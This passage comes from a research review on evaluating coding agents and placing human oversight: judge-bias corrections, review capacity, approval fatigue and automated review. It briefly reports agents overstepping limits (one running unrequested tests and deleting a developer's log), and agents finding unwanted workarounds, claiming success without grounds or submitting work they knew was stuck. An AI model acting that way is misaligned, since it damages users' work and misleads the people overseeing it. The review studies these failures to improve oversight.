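Rogan-Gladen gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Even PPI++ narrows the margin of error by less than a point compared with those labels, and no row comes near the precision needed to detect a two-point gain. A better judge or many more labels would help, but halving any of these margins takes about 800 labels.

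The greater danger is a confident answer in the wrong direction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (*J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap at about 15 points.

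The mathematics questions are closer to HULA's case, because the same judge's *J* was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other. The two models performed almost equally well, yet the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates gave a significant difference of nearly nine points. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between them.

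Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labelled sample contains a different mix of good and bad patches from the new ones. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a patch is correct, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. That condition seems hard to rely on when comparing versions of an agent. Labelling fresh patches from both versions is safer but costs more.

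### Dividing a budget

Adding tasks, repeating attempts and adding judges each reduce a different kind of noise. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) combines the three in one formula, which gives the following table.

| Spending on | Choice of tasks | Agent's runs | Judge's random errors | Judge's general harshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks | reduces | reduces | reduces | no effect |
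| More attempts per task | no effect | reduces | reduces | no effect |
| More judges | no effect | no effect | reduces | reduces |

If one judge is harsher than another, running more tasks won't average out the difference. Zhu and colleagues rotate several judges through the tasks, which costs no more than using one. On a chat benchmark with five judges, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of draws, and rotation lowered this to 20%. When the same judge scores two versions of one agent, its harshness mostly cancels out of the difference between them, but any favouritism towards one version remains.

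When tasks cost nothing, new tasks are always at least as good a purchase as repeats. But a task with its test cost about $202 in the earlier example, and an extra attempt by both versions costs $3.04. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of attempts per task:

attempts = √((cost of a task / cost of an extra attempt) × (run variance / task variance))

Wang's ratio of one to six between the two kinds of noise means a variance ratio of 36. The formula then gives about 49 attempts if the team uses its tasks for a single comparison, and about 11 if 20 comparisons share the cost of the tasks. With 20 comparisons and equal variances, it would give only two. A team can't know its variance ratio without first repeating some tasks.

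Some tasks can be given more repeats than others. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes an old rule, Neyman allocation, which gives more attempts to tasks with more variable results. For example, a task that the agent solves half the time needs many more repeats than one it always solves. Nobody knows beforehand how variable each task's results are, so some of the attempts have to be used to estimate this.

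Even a few repeats can show how far to trust a score. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) were limited to 1,100 answers on a coding benchmark of 880 tasks. They took one answer for every task and a second for 220 random tasks, then used the disagreements between first and second answers to calculate the confidence interval. It was narrower than with purely random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. Like the power formula, the interval covers only repeated answers to the same tasks, not how the score would vary on other tasks.

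Cutting tasks to allow more repeat runs is risky on SWE-bench Verified. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that reproducing the decisions supported by the full task set took 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 15% in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use.

This suggests that a team like HULA's should spend its money on repeated runs of both versions for tasks that already have sound tests. For other tasks, it should first have people label patches from both versions, because running the agent 50 times is of little use if the judge is biased toward one version.

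## At which stage does human judgement add the most?

Engineers have limited attention, so a team has to decide which stages of an agent's work they should focus on. The evidence suggests that human judgement adds the most at the task description and the plan when the request leaves something out, and at the code when the request is clear but the work is difficult. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has compared all the stages in one experiment with developers working on real code.

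### Five points of intervention

| Stage | What the person knows that the agent doesn't | Errors the person can catch | Cost of catching them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and clarifying the task | Why somebody wants the change, and what the team agreed in meetings | Missing or contradictory requirements | The agent plans and builds the wrong thing |
| Approving the plan | How the parts of the system fit together, and which approach the team prefers | Wrong files, a poor approach, unnecessary work | The agent's run, and the time people spend reading code they will throw away |
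| Steering during the work | How the project normally behaves, such as how long its tests take | Loops, detours, risky commands | Everything the agent does after the mistake, plus any damage to the environment |
| Reviewing the code | How colleagues and other programs rely on this code | Bugs, unhandled cases, code that is hard to maintain | Colleagues' time, or a fault in the product |
| Deciding to merge | Release plans, other changes in progress, how much risk the company accepts | A sound change at the wrong time, or one the product doesn't need | A fault that users run into, and the work of undoing the change |

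Suppose an online shop gives an agent the task "Give free shipping on large orders". The product manager knows that "large" means $50 or more, but the agent doesn't. If the agent asks, the product manager can answer in a minute. If it guesses $100, an engineer might notice the figure in the plan, or later in the code. If nobody notices, customers will pay for shipping that should have been free, and somebody will have to fix the code and refund them.

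If the agent has the right figure but writes `>` instead of `>=`, as in the earlier shipping example, the plan is correct, so only someone who reads or tests the code can catch the mistake.

Steering often depends on knowledge that people rarely write down. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed a developer who realised that some tests were failing because they were taking unusually long. In another session, the agent ran unrequested tests and deleted the log the developer was reading, and rejecting the patch afterwards would not have restored it.

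### What a check is worth

A simple rule gives the value of a check at any stage:

Value = (chance of an error × chance that the person catches it × loss avoided) − cost of attention

The loss avoided is what the error would cost if it came to light later, minus the cost of correcting it now.

The numbers in this example are invented. An error that reaches users takes up 300 minutes of engineers' time. Correcting a plan takes almost no time, while correcting finished code takes 60 minutes, so catching an error in code review saves 240 minutes. Reading the plan takes 5 minutes and catches 70% of misunderstandings, but no coding mistakes. Reading the code takes 25 minutes and catches 60% of coding mistakes but only 50% of misunderstandings, because the reviewer has to work out what the agent intended from many lines of code.

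| | Vague task | Clear but tricky task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misunderstanding | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of a coding mistake | 10% | 30% |
| Value of plan review | 0.4 × 0.7 × 300 − 5 = 79 minutes | 0.05 × 0.7 × 300 − 5 = 5.5 minutes |
| Value of code review | (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) × 240 − 25 = 37 minutes | (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6) × 240 − 25 = 24 minutes |

Plan review helps about twice as much as code review on the vague task, but less than a quarter as much on the clear one.

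The table shows the value of each review when it is the only check. If the engineer will read the code anyway, plan review saves 45 minutes on the vague task instead of 79, because code review would have caught half of the misunderstandings, though fixing them at that stage takes longer. On the clear task, plan review saves only about one minute, so the engineer could reasonably skip it.

Similarly, code review saves only about 4 minutes on the vague task once somebody has reviewed the plan. But this depends heavily on the stakes. If an error that reached users meant a loss of 3,000 minutes, as it might in a payments system, code review would still save 328 minutes. Where errors cause large losses, code review is therefore worthwhile even after the plan has been approved.

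The calculation also assumes that the two reviews miss errors independently. But an engineer who misreads the request when approving the plan will probably misread it again when reviewing the code. Having a second person review the code would then help more than having the same engineer do both reviews.

### Where developers put their effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

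- Advance control means configuring the agent before giving it a task, for example with standing instructions or a list of things it must never delete.
- Joint planning means drafting the plan with the agent and breaking the task into small parts. One developer wrote the central piece of code by hand when the agent kept missing the point.
- Live monitoring means following the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary.
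- Later review means reading the changes, running tests and asking for corrections.

Later review came up most often, and live monitoring was rare. The researchers suggest that developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable. One developer had to stop the run, rewrite the instructions and start again.

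Many developers used shortcuts when reviewing. Some assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done and read it instead of the code. Others treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One was willing to treat the source code as a "complete black box", provided people had made sure that the tests captured everything the product needed. That condition is hard to meet, given how many patches METR's maintainers rejected after they had passed their tests. Developers were more careful with existing systems than with prototypes, and one read and approved every line.

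The interviews show where these developers spent their effort, but not where that effort improved the code. The researchers acknowledge that the division into stages partly reflects their questions, because they asked specifically about the time before, during and after the agent's work.

For the field study *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers at Microsoft in early 2025. The developers used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to. They abandoned four issues for unrelated reasons and finished 16 of the other 29 with a patch they were satisfied with.

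| What the developer did | Success if they did | Success if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent one part of the task at a time, instead of the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge of the code | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code | 79% | 33% |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% | 60% |

These differences are large, but the developers chose their own approach, and each group contained only a handful of issues. A developer who is close to a solution has more reason to keep going and tidy up the code by hand, so success may have led to some of the involvement. The choice of approach could have biased the first row in the other direction, because one developer reported handing over whole issues only when they were self-contained. If others did the same, the whole-issue approach had easier tasks and still did worse.

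The first row doesn't isolate early involvement either, because a developer who divides the task plans more at the start but also reviews the code after every part. Kumar and colleagues describe this approach as safer because mistakes are found sooner. It took more work, with an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with seven.

Engineers approved 82% of HULA's plans but turned only 25% of the generated code into pull requests. These figures show where work stopped, but they don't establish that oversight helped most at code review. If an engineer corrected a plan and then got good code, the correction may be why the code was good, but the approval rate counts that task the same as one whose plan needed no changes. To measure what plan approval contributed, Atlassian would have had to skip it on a random selection of tasks and compare the results.

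### The case for stepping in early

Controlled tests give good evidence that missing information hurts coding agents and that supplying it helps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries with much of the detail removed. Agents were given the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a chance to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user and answered from the full issue.

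Asking questions raised the agents' resolve rate by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the rate it achieved with the full issue, while the weaker Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. But the agents rarely asked questions on their own, so the researchers had to make them compulsory. The simulated user could also tell the agents which files to change, which many people who report a bug would not know.

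Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed different kinds of information from the same benchmark's issues. Across 700 incomplete versions, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Success was most strongly associated with error messages and similar evidence of the failure, followed by details of how to implement the fix, and then a description of the expected behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but pasting in the error message seems an easy way to improve a bug report.

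Asking more questions did not reliably improve results. Some questions were about things the user couldn't be expected to know, such as the internal state of a program. The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. Its questions helped the coding agent as much as GPT-5's did, with an average of 3.0 per issue instead of 5.1.

An agent can't ask about everything at the start, because some gaps become visible only once it begins to work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task had three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details, and the agent could ask a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database,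 but 11% when it had only the task description.

A team therefore also needs a way to clarify the task after work has begun, which HULA's workflow made difficult.

### Waiting for the agent to ask

In escalation, an agent asks a person for help only when it needs it. If agents could tell when they needed help, people could leave them alone the rest of the time. Under the value rule, each minute of a person's attention would be worth more, because they would look only at cases where an error was likely.

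Agents were not good at it in Trinh and colleagues' tests. The table shows the software tasks, where each model had three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
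| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The fall in solved tasks is larger than it would be in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. The last two columns are more informative, and show that the models missed at least about two thirds of the gaps and that between 43% and 74% of their questions were irrelevant or repeated. A person would have spent time on those questions and still had to check the work.

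The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong assumptions, so they rarely asked questions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the field it hadn't trained on. Newer models may well do better too.

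Some obstacles are easier to recognise than a missing requirement. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took repair tasks that agents could solve and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. The evidence that an agent needed help usually appeared within a few steps, but agents often kept trying, found unwanted workarounds or claimed success without good grounds.

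Giving the agents a tool for requesting help reduced the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. For models that ignored the tool, adding a separate monitor nearly tripled the success rate once the researchers had removed the obstacle. But the requests often left out what the agent had already done and checked, so the person responding would have had to work this out first.

Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, propose a more structured exchange. An agent would send a "Consultation Request Pack" when it needed an expert's decision and a "Merge-Readiness Pack", with supporting evidence, when it had finished. The team would store people's answers alongside the code. This could well address the poor handovers that Chen and colleagues found, but the paper doesn't show that the packs would work.

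Even a good system for requesting help misses errors that the agent doesn't notice. If the agent is certain that "large orders" means $100 or more, it has no reason to ask. Requests for help are therefore useful alongside review but can't replace it.

### The case for reviewing at the end

A finished result contains errors that no plan could have shown, and seeing it can change what people want. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, several participants revised their request after seeing some or all of the result. Software teams also revise their requests this way, and early clarification cannot completely prevent it.

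The same study shows that giving people the chance to intervene may achieve little. Participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the actual one, and only three participants noticed.

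The second study tested different summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between formats, but participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A developer who reads the plan instead of the code could easily accept faulty code for the same reason.

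The final study tested a new interface that listed requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old interface (0.85). These estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, and they may not apply to code review because checking a web search differs from reading code.

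Early involvement can also do harm, because people sometimes make a good plan worse. The evidence comes from one of the few experiments that varied the stage at which people could intervene.

### Experiments that vary the timing

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people recruited online used an agent to complete everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings, in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out. The table shows the average share of tasks with a correct result.

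| | Agent carried out the plan alone | Person could intervene during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent planned alone | 54% | 53% |
| Person could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement helped consistently. Three of the six tasks started with plans rated 5 out of 5, and their average ratings fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 when people could edit them. Another task started with a faulty plan that combined two actions in one step, so the agent missed a transaction. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, while 10% to 13% did when they could edit it.

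In a sixth task, the plan was correct but the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary. Intervening during the work raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%, while editing the plan made almost no difference. This fits the value rule, since a check helps only if the error is already visible. But the participants had no knowledge that the agent lacked. An engineer who knows a project well should be less likely to spoil a good plan and more likely to repair a bad one.

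In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checks during the work with a single check at the end. Earlier checks help because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 21% chance of completing 30. The longer people wait to check, the more steps they have to search for the error and the more work the agent has to redo.

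The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time for confirming results, finding errors and redoing work. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent with and without checks during the work, in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks during the work reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. The gain may be smaller for a coding agent. The model assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong until a person corrects it, but a coding agent can often find a mistake by running tests and fix it without help.

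Only one of the three timing experiments used coding tasks, and it involved no people. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it at one of several fixed points in the agent's run, each set as a percentage of the number of actions the agent normally took with full information. The table shows the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

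| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (what to produce) | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input (which data to use) | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint (rules and limits) | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On these coding tasks, late information was less useful than early information but still much better than none. The average number of actions that turned out to be unnecessary rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the information came later. The warning in the paper's summary, that supplying information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it, was true of some results on another benchmark, which tests how agents use online tools, but not of the coding tasks.

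The coding results come from only 18 task variants, with 21 to 31 combinations of task and model in each row. Some tasks were so short that all five points fell on the agent's first action, which makes late information look better than it was. Gulati and colleagues also supplied the correct information automatically. An engineer would first have to notice that something was missing, which is harder in a large patch than in a short plan.

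None of these experiments compared plan approval with code review or the decision to merge, so they don't show at which stage human judgement adds the most in software work. A team can apply the value rule to its own agent by recording, for each patch it rejects or has to repair, the earliest stage at which someone could have seen the error. If most errors come from missing requirements, better task descriptions and plan reviews are probably worth the time. If most first appear in the code, that time is better spent reading code and writing tests.

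## How much can human reviewers catch, and at what pace?

In the worked example of plan review and code review, a reviewer who spends 25 minutes on a patch is assumed to catch 60% of its coding mistakes. Real reviewers may catch far fewer, especially when the queue is long, the agent is usually right and nothing looks wrong.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to each developer's own use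 of AI. The rest came from changes that affected all the developers at once, some of which may also have involved AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
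| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so on average each reviewer commented on hardly any more. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

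Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. These times include waiting, so they don't show how long anybody spent reading. The AI-labelled pull requests drew 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. In open-source projects, however, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code. The company's overall turnaround recovered in 2026, mainly because more changes skipped the slow queue for a commented review.

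### Why reverts don't settle the question

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly at this company, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but many quality problems don't lead to a revert.

People can only revert a fault they notice, and they may prefer to repair it. An engineer who finds the mistake in the earlier shipping example will probably just change `>` to `>=`. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never cause a revert either. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the estimated number of reverts per developer was up 40%, but the number of pull requests was up 80%.

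Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a more direct measure, tracing bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than human ones. But agents may have received easier tasks, and people have had less time to find bugs in recent changes.

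### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (the packaged versions that users install).

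The researchers explain this with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. For a single stage with equal weights, which is a simplification, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort are both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26.

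A bottleneck at review could explain the pattern, but so could one in testing, planning or deciding what to release. More releases also didn't clearly mean more useful software, since total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in four app marketplaces.

### How many faults people catch

Precise data on how often human reviewers catch problems in AI-written code are scarce, but a large experiment tested a simpler task, approving an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

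An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the block rate by less than one percentage point. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Spotting a dangerous command is also a different skill from finding a bug. Still, most testers approved commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

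In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

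A likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile. In interviews before the experiment, people said they examined an agent's work at first and stopped once it had done well. This is partly rational. By the value rule given earlier, if an agent's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, a careful check prevents only a tenth as much loss. But a person who has stopped looking closely can't tell which change is faulty, or notice that the error rate has gone back up.

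Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not be enough to counter this. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The label made them look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but their eye movements did not show that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults but did not measure how many of them the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

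### How approval becomes routine

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the commands are presumably safe. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts, and the fall from 17% to 5% in the experiment is consistent with that. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and give users more to disagree with.

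Experienced users choose to see fewer approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

Code review shows a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no comparable trend for human pull requests over the same months in overlapping repositories, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. Approval still rose with experience after the analysis controlled for the date, though only for 65% of reviewers. It is hard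 to tell whether fatigue or justified trust explains the rise without knowing how many of the approved changes were faulty.

Many pull requests get no human comment. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in open-source projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 15.9%. The figures were about the same for pull requests by humans in the same projects.

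| In projects with both kinds | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| A person took part in the review | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that were instructions to an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The main difference was that about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as fix a formatting error. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much evaluation people did.

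Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, among merged pull requests that people had written with AI, 79.0% received no comment or review from anyone but the submitter. The submitter may still have read the code carefully.

### How far engineers agree with one another

People also disagree about the same code, so their ratings are an imperfect standard for evaluating an LLM judge. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), groups of four graders marked the same work. No group, whatever its experience, came close to the agreement needed for even tentative conclusions. Two groups made up mostly of third-year students agreed no better than chance.

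Developers agree with each other more on some questions than on others. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found mostly moderate to good agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.81 on whether the code separated its functions logically and 0.53 on whether it used familiar patterns. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), people rating code summaries agreed more on whether the content was adequate (0.69 to 0.81) than on whether the summary was concise (0.57 to 0.58).

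This disagreement limits how well any judge can match a single engineer. Suppose each engineer's grade combines a judgement that all engineers share with random variation of their own. A perfect judge would reproduce the shared judgement but couldn't predict the random part, so

highest correlation with one engineer = √(correlation between two engineers)

Atlassian didn't publish how closely its engineers' grades agree, so we can't tell whether the 0.7 it reported for HULA's judge is a good result. If two engineers' grades correlate at 0.6, the limit is 0.77, and 0.7 would be close to the best possible result. If they correlate at 0.9, the limit is 0.95, and 0.7 would be mediocre.

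Averaging the grades of several engineers raises the limit, from 0.77 with one engineer to 0.90 with three if the correlation between any two is 0.6. But averaging removes only their random differences. If all three overlook the same silent defect, their grades will agree, and a judge that finds it will appear to be wrong.

### What might help

Smaller changes are probably easier to review, though the evidence is only observational. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that automated reviewers were less likely to find bugs in larger changes. For each standard deviation increase in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds of finding the bug fell by 41%, which would lower a 70% chance to 58%. Earlier research summarised in the paper also found that a smaller proportion of human comments were useful on larger changes. But large changes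 may contain bugs that are harder to find, and splitting one change into five doesn't reduce the number of lines somebody has to read. Pull requests grew at the company that doubled its output, from a median of 35 lines to 61.

Attaching evidence to each change could make checking easier. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of developers' session time. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents choose evidence to suit the task, such as a summary of how a data-processing program handled missing values. Jarmak similarly argues that verifying a change should take less effort than accepting it uncritically. These are proposals, and results so far are mixed. When Khojah and colleagues attached the supposed prompt to the labelled code, 14 of the 32 reviewers used it to work out what the code should do. But in the earlier study of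 a web-browsing agent, a list of requirements and assumptions made people faster but hardly more accurate. Evidence would probably help most if it made a silent defect visible, such as by showing the shipping charge on an order of exactly $50.

Automated first review has the strongest results. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 public pull requests with known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people found the other half later. The best automated reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings, at an average of $2.97 per review. It found 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped human review.

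The researchers also compare the agent's 71.9% with a human rate of 50%, and give a combined rate of 82.1%. The 50% results from their choosing equal numbers of bugs from each group, so it doesn't measure human ability. The rates also exclude bugs that nobody has found. The agents did up to 25.5% worse on one company's private code, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. People were better than the agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, which is a good reason to keep them involved.

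The benchmark did not penalise false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a panel of AI agents judged most findings outside the list of known bugs to be real, which suggests that false alarms may be less common than they seem. But a real bug may still be too minor to fix, and in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, well below the rate for human suggestions.

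An automated review can also change how people read code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers started from an AI-written review. They concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. Yang and colleagues, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, add that the developers found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time. Reading the change before seeing the automated findings might prevent this narrow focus, but it would also give up some of the time that automation is meant to save.

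Teams could instead reserve human attention for risky changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code has become a rubber stamp, and proposes that people step in only when a reviewing agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. This is still a proposal for code review, but Anthropic's automated check works in a similar way for commands and was tested in the experiments described above. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

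A team that lets low-risk changes through without human review should still inspect a random sample, because it may be wrong about which changes are low-risk. Suppose reviewers examine 100 such changes and find no serious faults. If they never miss a serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the changes have one. If they catch only half of the serious faults, that limit rises to almost 6%.

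## How can an agent be evaluated when a person is part of the system?

An offline benchmark measures the agent alone, but a company deploys the agent and the engineer together. HULA's team also observed live use and ran a survey, but the 1 to 2% gains it wanted to detect were in the agent's solo score, which can rise without improving the pair's results.

### How a weaker agent can make a stronger pair

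Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks (all the numbers are invented). Working alone, agent A solves 60 and agent B solves 50. In practice, an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each patch and repairs the wrong ones. Agent A never asks questions, and its patches are long and take an hour each to repair. Agent B asks the engineer a question on 40 of the tasks. Each answer takes the engineer three minutes, and with the answers agent B solves 65 tasks. Its patches are short and take half an hour each to repair.

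| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 60 | 50 |
| Solved with the engineer's answers | 60 | 65 |
| Time answering questions | 0 | 120 minutes |
| Time reviewing | 1,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
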